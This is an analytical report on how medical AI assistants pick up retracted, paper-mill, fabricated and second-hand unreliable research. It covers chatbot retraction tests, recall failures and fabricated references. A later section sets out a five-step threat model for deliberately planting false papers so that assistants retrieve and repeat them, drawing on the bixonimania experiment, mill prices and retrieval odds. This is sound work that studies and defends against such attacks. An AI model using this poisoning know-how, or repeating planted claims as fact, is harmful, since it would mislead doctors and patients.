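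Of these references, 100 were to papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions of any author on Retraction Watch's list. Half of these papers had been retracted. The other 32 references were to papers by different people who share his surname and first initial.

| References | Number | Average share called retracted | Range across chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldt, retracted | 50 | 42.74% | 0–94% |
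| Boldt, not retracted | 50 | 17.76% | 0–54% |
| Other authors named J. Boldt | 32 | 4.53% | 0–21.88% |

On average, the chatbots classified about 70 per cent of the list correctly. A chatbot that classified every paper as not retracted would have scored 62 per cent.

The chatbots that found more of the retracted papers also tended to flag more of Boldt's valid ones (a correlation of 0.826). Much of the difference between the chatbots may therefore come from how readily they flag any paper by Boldt, not from the information they have about each one. The chatbot that found 94 per cent of the retracted papers would be a poor choice if it also flagged half of his valid papers. Web search could also explain part of the very wide range in results, but Reis and colleagues don't say which chatbots used it.

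The chatbots flagged Boldt's retracted papers more than twice as often as his valid ones, so they had some information beyond his reputation. But his reputation probably raised both rates, since they flagged his valid papers about four times as often as papers by other people called J. Boldt. Few authors are so closely associated with retraction, so the 43 per cent is a poor guide to how chatbots would do on an ordinary reference list.

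The group repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later, using both the original prompt and a shorter one, and got different answers. Retraction Watch's report doesn't give a rate of agreement between the two rounds. It says the chatbots began to use hedged labels in the second round, such as "worth double-checking", which Metze calls useless in practice. The congress abstract reports the same wording from Llama 4 and similar wording from Perplexity, but doesn't mention a second round. Many of the chatbots also told the user to check PubMed and the Retraction Watch database, which is good advice. Hedged labels could help if they covered only a few references, but if they covered most of the list, the author would still have nearly all the checking to do.

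### Why a model may not connect a paper with its retraction

A language model learns by adjusting its internal parameters to predict the next word in its training text. It doesn't store that text as separate documents, and it has no retraction-status field that someone could update. An article, its retraction notice and a news story about it are usually separate texts. Thelwall suggests that models usually don't retain retractions, or retain them in a form that is rarely retrieved when the model is given a title and abstract.

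Research on other kinds of facts shows how this could happen. A news story may refer to "Wakefield's vaccine paper" without giving its title. To use that story, a model given only the title and abstract would have to identify the paper as Wakefield's and then recall that *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested two-step recall with invented facts. They trained four models on pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in a separate document, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

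The models knew both facts in each pair but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They did far better when they could write out the steps, and they could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes other researchers' finding that a model can identify the linking item, here Hay, and still not use it in later stages of its processing. By analogy, a model should learn about a retraction more easily when the label is in the same document as the abstract. Most of the retracted papers Gracia sampled in peS2o had no such label.

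This analogy has limits. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training, and they warn that artificial experiments can make models look less capable than they are. In Thelwall's test, DeepSeek R1 recognised the fewest retractions of the three models, even though it is designed to reason in writing before it answers, which should have helped if two-step recall were the whole problem. The models differ in other ways, but DeepSeek R1 may not have learned about many of these retractions, or its reasoning may not have included recalling them.

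The order in which training text states a fact can matter too. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives an example from the experiment's training sentences, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the researchers gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce her name than a random word. A model that has read "Wakefield's paper claimed a link between a vaccine and autism" may similarly fail to name Wakefield when given the claim.

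Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this problem persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because most facts appear rarely in the text. The retraction of an obscure laboratory study, for example, may be mentioned only in the retraction notice. The researchers reduced the problem by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact.

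The mechanism would fit the pattern in Boldt's results. The phrase "Boldt's papers were retracted" connects the retractions to his name, which a reference list supplies, but doesn't identify which of his papers are still valid. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) proposes giving each training document an identifier and teaching the model to cite it. Such a model could name the article behind a claim, and software could then check whether that article had been retracted.

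### What changes when the model has a label

Gracia's test with 59 pairs of original and corrected passages from European Union law shows more fully what a label changes. For example, the French version of one directive said that employers must keep certain records for at least one year, when it should have said two. Both versions are good French and plausible law, so the wording doesn't show which one applies.

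Gracia first asked five models about the 59 provisions without showing them any documents. In 57 per cent of the answers, the models gave neither version. When they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45 per cent of the time. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know".

In the side-by-side test that followed, each pair appeared in both orders, with three amounts of information.

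| Information with the two passages | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the law and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, plus dates and a label for the original and the correction | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose by position, picking the second passage 82 to 95 per cent of the time. They chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, they chose the corrected version 99 to 100 per cent of the time, and chose the same version in both orders for 235 of the 236 pairs. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose the corrected version only 65 per cent of the time even with labels, so a label may not be enough for a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy.

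The nearest medical equivalent is the pair of PREDIMED reports. If an assistant retrieved both abstracts without dates or labels, it might favour one only because of its place in the prompt. With labels, it would probably prefer the 2018 report, but that prediction extrapolates from law to medicine. Gracia's labels identified the correction, and the question asked which passage applied. A medical assistant may have ten passages, only one of them labelled, and a treatment question that doesn't mention retraction.

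Most retracted papers also have no corrected version to use instead, so the model has to drop the finding or report it with a warning, and then answer from whatever else it has retrieved. Gracia's test did not require a model to do this.

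## How do unretracted fakes and second-hand citations reach an answer?

Most tests of assistants used papers that journals had retracted or critics had publicly questioned, so there was a warning for the tools to find. A paper-mill article that nobody has caught has no such warning. An assistant that retrieves one will probably cite it as ordinary evidence, and a user who checks its retraction status will find nothing wrong. A false finding can also reach an answer second-hand, through a review, guideline or encyclopedia article that drew on the unreliable paper and was never corrected.

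### Papers without a notice

There is very little direct evidence on how often assistants cite such papers. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026), which compares five AI tools for academic research, comes closest. It mentions that some of the sources the tools listed came from predatory journals, but doesn't say how many. With duplicates removed from each tool's list, You.com, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Consensus listed 150 sources in total, and DeepSeek listed none, so the predatory share could be 2 in 150 or 50 in 150. No test of a medical assistant on unretracted paper-mill or predatory articles has come to light, though one may exist.

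Such a test is hard to design because no agreed list of undetected fakes exists. For retracted papers, a researcher can take a list from Retraction Watch and mark an answer wrong if it cites a listed paper without a warning. If a researcher instead used the 261,245 cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged, an unknown share of the "failures" would be citations of genuine work. The lists of predatory journals contradict each other. A researcher could save a few thousand answers now and count, three years later, how many cite papers that journals have since retracted as paper-mill work.

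Until someone does that, the results for retracted papers give a rough indication. In Yao and colleagues' stem-cell test, Grok 3 found retracted papers about as often as sound ones, so an undetected fake that matches the question equally well should turn up about as often, with no retraction for the model to mention. In the same test, ChatGPT would have used retracted papers without a warning about 80 per cent of the time, instead of 30, if there had been no retraction notices to find. The questions practically asked for the paper, so 80 per cent is far too high an estimate for everyday use, but the comparison shows how much the low rates in such tests depend on journals having already issued retractions.

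Journals often retract papers late. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and for a quarter of the trials it was more than seven years. Until a trial was retracted, even a perfect check of retraction status would have passed it. Retraction Watch had marked 172 of the trials (12.9 per cent) as paper-mill products. Scancar and colleagues' classifier did not cover clinical trials, so this count is useful evidence that mills produce them too, although it only includes trials that journals have retracted.

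### Chatbot phrases in Google Scholar

Some suspect papers are easy to recognise because they still contain a chatbot's words. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar for two stock ChatGPT phrases, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They read the 227 papers they retrieved and judged that 139 involved undeclared use of ChatGPT or a similar tool.

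Twenty of the 139 were about health. Thirteen appeared in journals outside the main indexes, four in indexed journals, two as working papers and one as a student paper. An assistant that searched only indexed journals would have missed most of them but could still have found four.

Haider and colleagues also found the health papers at 46 web addresses on 20 sites, including 15 on ResearchGate, where researchers upload their work. If a journal retracted one of these papers, the copies would probably stay up without a retraction notice, like the old copy of the PREDIMED report. Google Scholar has no filter for peer-reviewed work and lists these papers among ordinary results.

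The study is evidence that the papers are easy to find, but not that assistants cite them. It is also weak evidence of how many exist, because the search misses any paper whose author deleted the telltale sentence, and newer chatbots probably produce these phrases less often. However, a leftover phrase mainly shows that nobody read the manuscript carefully. The researchers thought that almost all the papers contained generated text throughout, but they did not analyse in detail which parts were fabricated. Some of the papers may report real data in text written by a chatbot, and for those "GPT-fabricated" is a stronger label than the evidence supports.

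A human reader who reached the phrase would probably stop trusting the paper, but the retriever may give the model a different passage that doesn't contain it.

### From a retracted trial to a guideline

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant whether to offer letrozole, a tablet that stimulates the ovaries, on its own to a couple with unexplained infertility. The assistant answers no and cites a 2019 guideline from the Canadian Fertility and Andrology Society. The guideline is genuine and nobody has retracted it. According to it, aromatase inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes letrozole, have no benefit over the older drug clomiphene when used alone.

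Xu and colleagues trace that guideline recommendation to a 2014 systematic review that pooled four trials, one of which is now retracted. The trials compared the two drugs by the number of dominant follicles, the ones most likely to release an egg. Across all four trials, the average difference was −0.40 follicles (95 per cent interval −1.68 to 0.89), which is compatible with no difference. Without the retracted trial, it was 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23), a small but statistically clear difference in the opposite direction.

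The doctor's question and the assistant's answer are invented, but the links from the trial to the guideline are real. Nobody seems to have documented a real answer of this kind. To discover the problem, the doctor would have to open the guideline, find the review it relied on and look up each trial in that review.

The recommendation may still be right. The couple wants a baby, and a fifth of a follicle might make no difference to their chances. The guideline may also have rested on other evidence. How much retracted trials matter can vary even within one guideline, as a second example from Xu and colleagues shows. In a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery, removing 16 retracted trials out of 19 reversed the direction of a comparison between droperidol and granisetron, but a 2014 guideline that cited the review did not use that result. All eight trials behind the review's comparison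 of dizziness with droperidol and with a placebo have also been retracted. The guideline did call the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established, partly because of such meta-analyses.

Most tests of assistants would miss second-hand contamination. An overview would have passed Labenbacher and colleagues' test if it left out a retracted trial but repeated the trial's result from a review. OpenEvidence's good overviews may therefore have repeated some findings from retracted papers without naming the papers.

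### How often a retracted trial changes the pooled result

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate, and a systematic review often contains many meta-analyses. In the VITALITY project, Xu and colleagues searched everything that had cited the 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of these trials, in 4,095 meta-analyses. Sixty trained student volunteers extracted the data in two independent groups. The researchers reproduced the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses and recalculated each without the retracted trials.

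| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% | 6.8 to 10.1 |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2 to 17.9 |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% | 18.5 to 22.8 |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% | 2.5 to 5.2 |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5 to 17.9 |

About four in five of the meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance when the retracted trials were removed, so an assistant that cites a contaminated review will often give a conclusion that still holds without them. The typical affected meta-analysis had one retracted trial among about six. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 trials as for those with 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6 and 8.0 per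 cent), so second-hand contamination may matter more when a doctor asks about side effects.

In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. Xu and colleagues count these as changes in both direction and significance, because no evidence is left. They report 218 such changes in total, so these meta-analyses may account for most of them. Losing every trial is arguably worse for a patient than a reversed result, because no unretracted trial supports the published conclusion.

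However, a changed result does not prove that the retracted trial was false, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change whether a borderline result is significant. This seems to have happened often in Xu and colleagues' study. Removing retracted trials changed significance in 15.7 per cent of meta-analyses where the trials had data problems, and in 16.0 per cent where journals had retracted them for other reasons. If false data were the main cause of the changes, the first figure should be clearly higher. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also removing one randomly chosen unretracted trial from each meta-analysis and counting how often that changed the result.

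*The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* reports that earlier studies differ on the size of the effect. One covered 229 meta-analyses that cited retracted work and found that removing it did not significantly alter the results. Another reanalysed 22 meta-analyses, and the results of more than half changed. VITALITY is far larger than either, so I would use its figures, but only for meta-analyses that pooled a retracted trial. It does not estimate what share of all meta-analyses did so.

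Xu and colleagues identified 157 guideline documents that summarised evidence from 68 of the badly affected reviews. The droperidol example shows that such a document may not use the affected result, so this count probably overstates how many recommendations should change. Xu and colleagues could also have missed some guidelines, because they searched only English-language documents and did not look for guidelines that cited a retracted trial directly.

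Xu and colleagues looked for systematic reviews that had pooled any of 1,330 retracted trials, and found them for 312. Those 312 trials contaminated about three reviews each on average, which is the figure they report for a retracted trial. The average over all 1,330 is about 0.6.

Many review authors could not have known about the problem, because 523 of the 847 reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted. The other 324 (38 per cent) came out afterwards, when a search of the Retraction Watch database might have revealed it. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 per cent of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction. Cochrane reviews, which many doctors regard as the most careful, accounted for 19 of the 68 badly affected reviews.

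### Citations that leave out the retraction

Ordinary research papers can pass on a retracted finding too, usually in a single sentence with a reference. To measure how often this continues after a retraction, Gracia drew 400 papers at random from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Of these, 212 (53 per cent; 95 per cent interval 48 to 58) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction.

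The median number of late citations per paper was one, apparently counted over all 397 papers, including the 185 that had none. The mean was 5.6, but one paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations, and without it the mean falls to about 4. OpenAlex marks 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so authors who looked there today would nearly always see the label.

Gracia's sample covers all fields. In medicine the proportion may be higher, at least for some topics. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a systematic review, found that 621 of 792 retracted articles with any citations (78 per cent) had received at least one after retraction. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the microRNA figure leaves out articles that nobody ever cited and includes citations from the first months after a retraction, when many of the citing papers would already have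 been in press. The review also found that 30 per cent of the articles gained more citations after retraction than before, but an article retracted within a year of publication has had little time to collect any beforehand.

Citing a paper after its retraction does no harm if the citation tells readers about the retraction, but in biomedicine few do. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected the sentences that cited retracted papers in open-access articles from PubMed Central. Of the 13,252 sentences from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged it. The researchers also found that authors cited the papers in much the same way before and after retraction.

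Citations of famous retracted papers mention the retraction more often. Hsiao and Schneider list an earlier study of Wakefield's paper in which 360 of 502 citations from 2011 to 2018 (72 per cent) mentioned the retraction. For dentistry papers the share was again 5.4 per cent, and for 54 papers on a diagnostic imaging method it was 1.1 per cent. Chatbots also seem to do best on well-known disputes, so a doctor who asks about a little-known scanning technique may get no warning from either the citing authors or the chatbot.

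Gracia tried to determine how the late citations used the retracted papers, but the check on those readings failed, mainly because publishers' sites blocked the reading software. Of the 24 citations that passed the check, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia reports these as individual cases rather than as a rate, which is right for so few.

Removing a retracted paper from the index leaves the sentences that cite it in other articles. The retriever can return a short, unhedged, on-topic sentence such as "this microRNA slows the growth of bone tumours", followed by a reference number, and the assistant will then cite the article that contains it. If the software dropped the reference list when it split the article, the model cannot match the number to a paper.

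The link to the original can disappear after one more citation step. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper in which researchers took 35 articles that had described its methods or results and examined 161 articles that cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 (14 per cent) relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. One paper cannot establish a general rate. But software that checked every reference in those 23 articles would not have found that paper's retraction.

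### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is another second-hand source of retracted findings, and its pages can reach an assistant through both training data and live search. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages of the English edition, making 1,181 pairs of paper and page. In 608 of these pairs, an editor had added the citation before the retraction, and in 237 an editor had added it afterwards with no warning in the text. In the other 336, the text mentioned the retraction from the start.

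Of the 845 citations that needed fixing, editors had removed 464 and added a warning to the text for 103. The remaining 278 (33 per cent) were still uncorrected in October 2024. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. In the health sciences it was 1,846 days, about five years, compared with 228 days in the physical sciences.

These figures depend on a strict definition of a correction. Shi and colleagues counted only changes visible in the main text, because many readers never look at the references. RetractionBot, a program that adds warnings to the reference section, had flagged 59 per cent of the citations in their analysis at some point while they were uncorrected. A person who checked the references would therefore see more warnings than the study counts. A language model might miss these warnings, because software that extracts an article's text may drop the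 reference section.

The definition may be too generous in another respect. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected once it had disappeared from the page, even if the claim it supported remained. If an editor deletes only the reference, nothing connects the remaining claim to the retracted paper. They do not report how often this happened.

Wikipedia's health pages also seem to cite retracted papers disproportionately. Shi and colleagues calculated that Wikipedia cites 2.2 per cent of retracted papers in the health sciences and 0.64 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 3.4. This is probably because surprising results attract press coverage, which brings them to the attention of both Wikipedia's editors and the critics who later get them retracted. Editors took longer to correct references to retracted papers with more academic citations, so the claims that look best supported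 to a newcomer may stay on the page longest.

### References to papers that do not exist

Some references in medical papers cite works that don't exist. In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 invented ones, or about one in 24,000, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. The invented references appeared in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of those papers.

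Timing partly explains that percentage. The rate rose fastest from mid-2024, so many of the papers were only months old when the audit ended in February 2026, and journals usually take longer than that to correct a paper. Still, an assistant searching PubMed Central would have found no correction or retraction on about 2,765 of the 2,810 papers.

The team counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of four databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The researchers used AI to separate invented references from real papers cited under shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). They estimated how many flagged references were invented but not how many invented ones the software missed,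 according to Practical Neurology, so the total is best read as a minimum. The team could not determine the cause but names paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of chatbots as possibilities.

Invented references were 57 per cent more common in review articles than in other papers, The Decoder reports. Guideline authors and assistants both rely on reviews, which can pass invented references on to them second-hand. In the worst case described, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urological surgery did not exist. An assistant that summarised this paper would cite a real article, and the doctor would have to check that article's references to discover that many of them were invented.

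Citing a paper that does not exist is a different fault from citing a real but bad one, and a user needs different checks to catch each.

| What the answer cites | If the user looks it up | If the user checks its retraction status |
|---|---|---|
| An invented paper | No such paper turns up | There is nothing to check |
| A retracted paper | The paper exists | The retraction appears, if the database has recorded it |
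| A paper-mill article that nobody has caught | The paper exists | No problem appears |
| A guideline that relies on a retracted trial | The guideline exists | No problem appears unless the user also checks the trials behind it |

An invented reference is the easiest of these to catch, since a search for the title is usually enough. It adds no false result of its own, though the sentence that cites it may be true, false or unsupported. A fabricated trial contains numbers that a reviewer can pool and a model can quote, and a title search doesn't expose it because the paper exists.

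Models also invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55 per cent named a paper that the researchers could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 per cent, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21 per cent of the references it did give were invented.

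The researchers also tested whether models repeat invented references that are already in print. Fifty of the passages had originally contained one. The titles the models gave bore little resemblance to the originals, and only 0.1 per cent of the identifiers matched. Models without search therefore seem to make up new references instead of repeating published fakes. An assistant that reads an affected paper could still copy a fake reference from it, but this test did not cover that case.

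In another 12 per cent of responses, the model named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. One response paired the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Software that checked for retractions by that number would look up the orthodontics paper, and could clear the reference without checking the heart study.

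## What does accidental contamination show about planting false papers on purpose?

Paper mills, predatory journals and honest authors who made mistakes have put thousands of unreliable papers where medical assistants can find them. None of these people were trying to mislead an AI system, so it is natural to worry that someone who did try would succeed easily. That argument has five premises:

1. Someone can get a false paper published, or post it online without a journal.
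2. The databases or websites that assistants search will include it.
3. A retriever will return it for the question the planter cares about.
4. The model will believe it, in the loose sense of stating its claim as fact.
5. Nobody will correct it before it has misled people.

All five steps must succeed for the same paper, so the overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each step worked half the time, about one planted paper in 32 would succeed. If each worked 80 per cent of the time, about one in three would. Planters can also make several attempts. With a one in 32 chance each time, 20 independent attempts would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success, though real attempts would not be fully independent because they would often fail for the same reason.

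Accidental cases provide evidence about these steps separately, from different papers. Retraction records cover papers that journals had already accepted. Tests of assistants mostly use papers that databases already list. Nobody seems to have followed a batch of false manuscripts from the beginning to an assistant's answer. The closest is an experiment with a disease that a Swedish researcher made up.

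### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how a statement on the web becomes an answer from a language model. She invented bixonimania, a pink discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Doctors should have recognised the name as wrong, because "mania" is a psychiatric term. She told Scientific American that she had consulted physicians and patients to minimize any harm (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

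Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author was the fictional Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a real condition |
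| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the journal *Cureus* cites the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Both preprints contain plain admissions of fabrication. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) describes software that supposedly recognises the disease in photographs, and its results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) reports a randomised trial in "fifty made-up individuals". It gives results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI, and its "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are green to red.

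The abstracts contain almost none of these jokes, although press coverage treats the jokes as proof that the assistants missed the obvious. The first abstract describes a rare disorder, gives its frequency as 1 in 90,000 people and reports 92 per cent accuracy. Its only giveaway is the same impossible range of wavelengths for blue light. The second abstract has that range and the impossible skin types, but neither abstract admits that anything is made up. A system that retrieved only abstracts, or only one passage from each paper, could have missed every admission. The experiment therefore shows that nothing in these systems reliably caught the hoax, but not that a model received the words "this entire paper is made up" and used the paper anyway.

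#### What the assistants told people

Three assistants repeated the claim in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's summary of Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Gemini also recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, according to the Greek newspaper article *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (To Vima, 2026).

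To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April. According to the preprint server's record, the first preprint (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) was received on 15 April and put online on 26 April. If these dates are right, neither preprint can have caused that answer. Copilot may have found the blog posts, or it may have answered as if an unfamiliar word in the user's question were real. Osmanovic Thunström could have distinguished these explanations by asking Copilot about a second invented disease that she had not written about online, but the published accounts mention no such control.

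Better evidence comes from Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, which reports that one assistant told users that bixonimania affected one person in 90,000. The first preprint gave the same figure, and a model is very unlikely to have invented it independently, so the assistant must have used the planted material in some way. The figure may have come from the first blog post instead, which was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" and could have included it.

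Osmanovic Thunström's explanation covers both training data and live web access. The earliest answers more likely came from live search, because some assistants were describing the disease within weeks of the first post, and developers take months to collect text, train a model and release it. If so, these answers are evidence of what a search engine returned that month, but little evidence that anyone had altered a model's training.

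The published accounts don't include the number of questions asked or the share of answers that mentioned the disease. The experiment therefore shows that a planted claim can reach users of several major assistants, but it gives no rate to compare with the tests on retracted papers. The accounts also describe tests only of general assistants, not of products built for clinicians.

#### How the disease got into a journal

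In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) describe 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at an Indian hospital. In one sentence of the discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and say that research into the mechanism is under way.

The claim fitted their own results well. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones 6.6 hours, so a disease caused by screens would have seemed to explain the difference. Paper-mill findings can enter honest work in the same way, because authors are less likely to check a reference that supports what they already think.

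According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because it included three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagree with the retraction. The notice does not allege that the patients or measurements were false, so this retraction, too, reveals little about whether the main findings are correct.

The article brought the invented disease into PubMed Central, an archive that medical assistants search, although Osmanovic Thunström's team had submitted nothing to it. She believes the citation led assistants to present the disease as real more confidently, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but the accounts don't compare answers from before and after the article appeared. They also identify no other citing article, although some refer to several.

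#### After the disclosure

Around the time of *Nature*'s report, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or fringe. Straight Arrow News later asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. When the reporter asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three said it was not a real disease. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, OpenAI said its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google said the earlier answers came from older models.

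Better models may partly explain the improvement. But by then, anyone who searched for the word would also have found *Nature*'s article, a Wikipedia page and dozens of news stories explaining the hoax, so an assistant with web search would probably have given better answers even if its model hadn't changed. Someone who planted false papers and kept quiet about it would create no such coverage.

### What a false paper costs

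Journals have retracted thousands of fabricated medical papers, so they clearly do publish them. These accidental cases show less clearly what an outsider would have to do to get a particular false claim published.

The best price data come from BuyTheBy, Richardson and colleagues' dataset of 18,710 advertisements. The median price of a first-author place on an academic article was 788 US dollars, and prices ranged from 57 to 5,631 dollars. Later places cost less, down to a median of 420 dollars for the fifth. Buying the first five places at their median prices would cost about 3,000 dollars.

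The 788 dollars buys a name on a paper that the mill has already written, and the customer picks from a list of topics. That isn't the price of planting a claim, because someone planting one needs a particular finding and hardly cares whose name is on the paper. Richardson and colleagues describe no listing that lets a buyer choose the result, and a mill might charge more for that or refuse.

Planting a paper can also cost far less than a mill charges. Osmanovic Thunström wrote her own papers and posted them on a free preprint server. The server's checks stopped neither paper, and it took ten days to approve the first and two to post the second. Reaching assistants that search the open web may therefore cost almost nothing. The mill price is more relevant to assistants that search only journal articles, because a planter would need a journal to accept the paper.

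BuyTheBy doesn't show how often a sale leads to a publication. Richardson and colleagues did not try to link advertisements to published articles, and they warn that articles often appear somewhere other than the venue first advertised. The 18,710 advertisements don't each represent a separate paper. Those with prices cover 5,567 distinct products, including textbooks and patents. The researchers chose the seven businesses partly because their advertisements were easy to process, so the median for these sellers may not represent the whole market.

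BuyTheBy lists some of what mills offered for sale, and retraction databases list some of the fakes that were published and later caught. Someone could match the two to estimate the success rate that the first premise depends on. Richardson and colleagues think many of the advertisements contain enough information to match them.

The dataset is also weak evidence of how often mills reach the databases that medical assistants search. Scopus appears in 12,012 of the advertisements and PubMed or MEDLINE in only 21, but sellers mention whatever their customers' employers reward. Many journals are in both Scopus and PubMed, so an advertisement that mentions only Scopus can still lead to a paper in PubMed.

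One of the seven businesses, a Russian seller, contaminated a source of data on purpose. When it found out that Richardson and colleagues were monitoring its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles derived from published articles. The site had only 7,907 genuine pages. The researchers could remove the fakes because every one listed a price of zero and had no working purchase button. So at least one mill was willing to add false records in bulk when it had a reason to. But it was protecting its business from investigators, and the episode is not evidence that mills care what an AI system tells a doctor.

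### Getting indexed and retrieved

Accidental contamination is strong evidence that planted papers could enter large collections built without much selection. The dataset peS2o contained roughly a third of the retracted papers that Gracia searched for, and articles from publishers that had failed the National Library of Medicine's review entered PubMed Central because authors deposited them. Neither finding shows that a particular false paper would enter a particular assistant's index. A company could restrict its index to guidelines and a few hundred journals. Fakes would still get in, since paper mills have reached highly cited journals too, but someone planting a paper could not count on that paper being included.

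Accidental cases are easiest to read too much into when judging whether a planted paper would be retrieved. Grok 3 retrieved most of the retracted papers in Yao and colleagues' stem-cell test, but each question came from a paper's own conclusion. Someone who plants a false paper can't choose what doctors ask, and the paper has to compete with everything else on the subject for perhaps ten places in the model's input.

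The fewer papers match a question, the more likely the system is to include any one of them. If *N* papers match about equally well and the system keeps *k* of them, each has a chance of about *k*/*N* of being included. With ten places, that chance is 0.5 per cent if 2,000 papers match and 83 per cent if twelve do, and inclusion is certain if only eight do. A paper written to match the question would do better than an average one, but how much better depends on the retriever and on how the user words the question.

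The word "bixonimania" appeared only in the planted texts and whatever had copied them, so no other sources competed with them when a user typed the name. Chatbots suggested it much less readily when real diseases also fit the symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. She was relieved that it wasn't the first suggestion.

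That sequence is the closest the experiment came to testing planted evidence against genuine evidence, and the genuine evidence mostly prevailed. However, she had made little effort to promote the planted material. She says she "sprinkled" a few mentions around, without a mass campaign, and she expected the blog posts and preprints to have no effect.

### Whether the model states the claim as fact

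Accidental cases suggest that a model often accepts a false passage once it has been given one. When Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about claims from retracted papers, it endorsed them in about half of its answers. But the model answered from training alone, so the result does not show how a model treats a retrieved passage.

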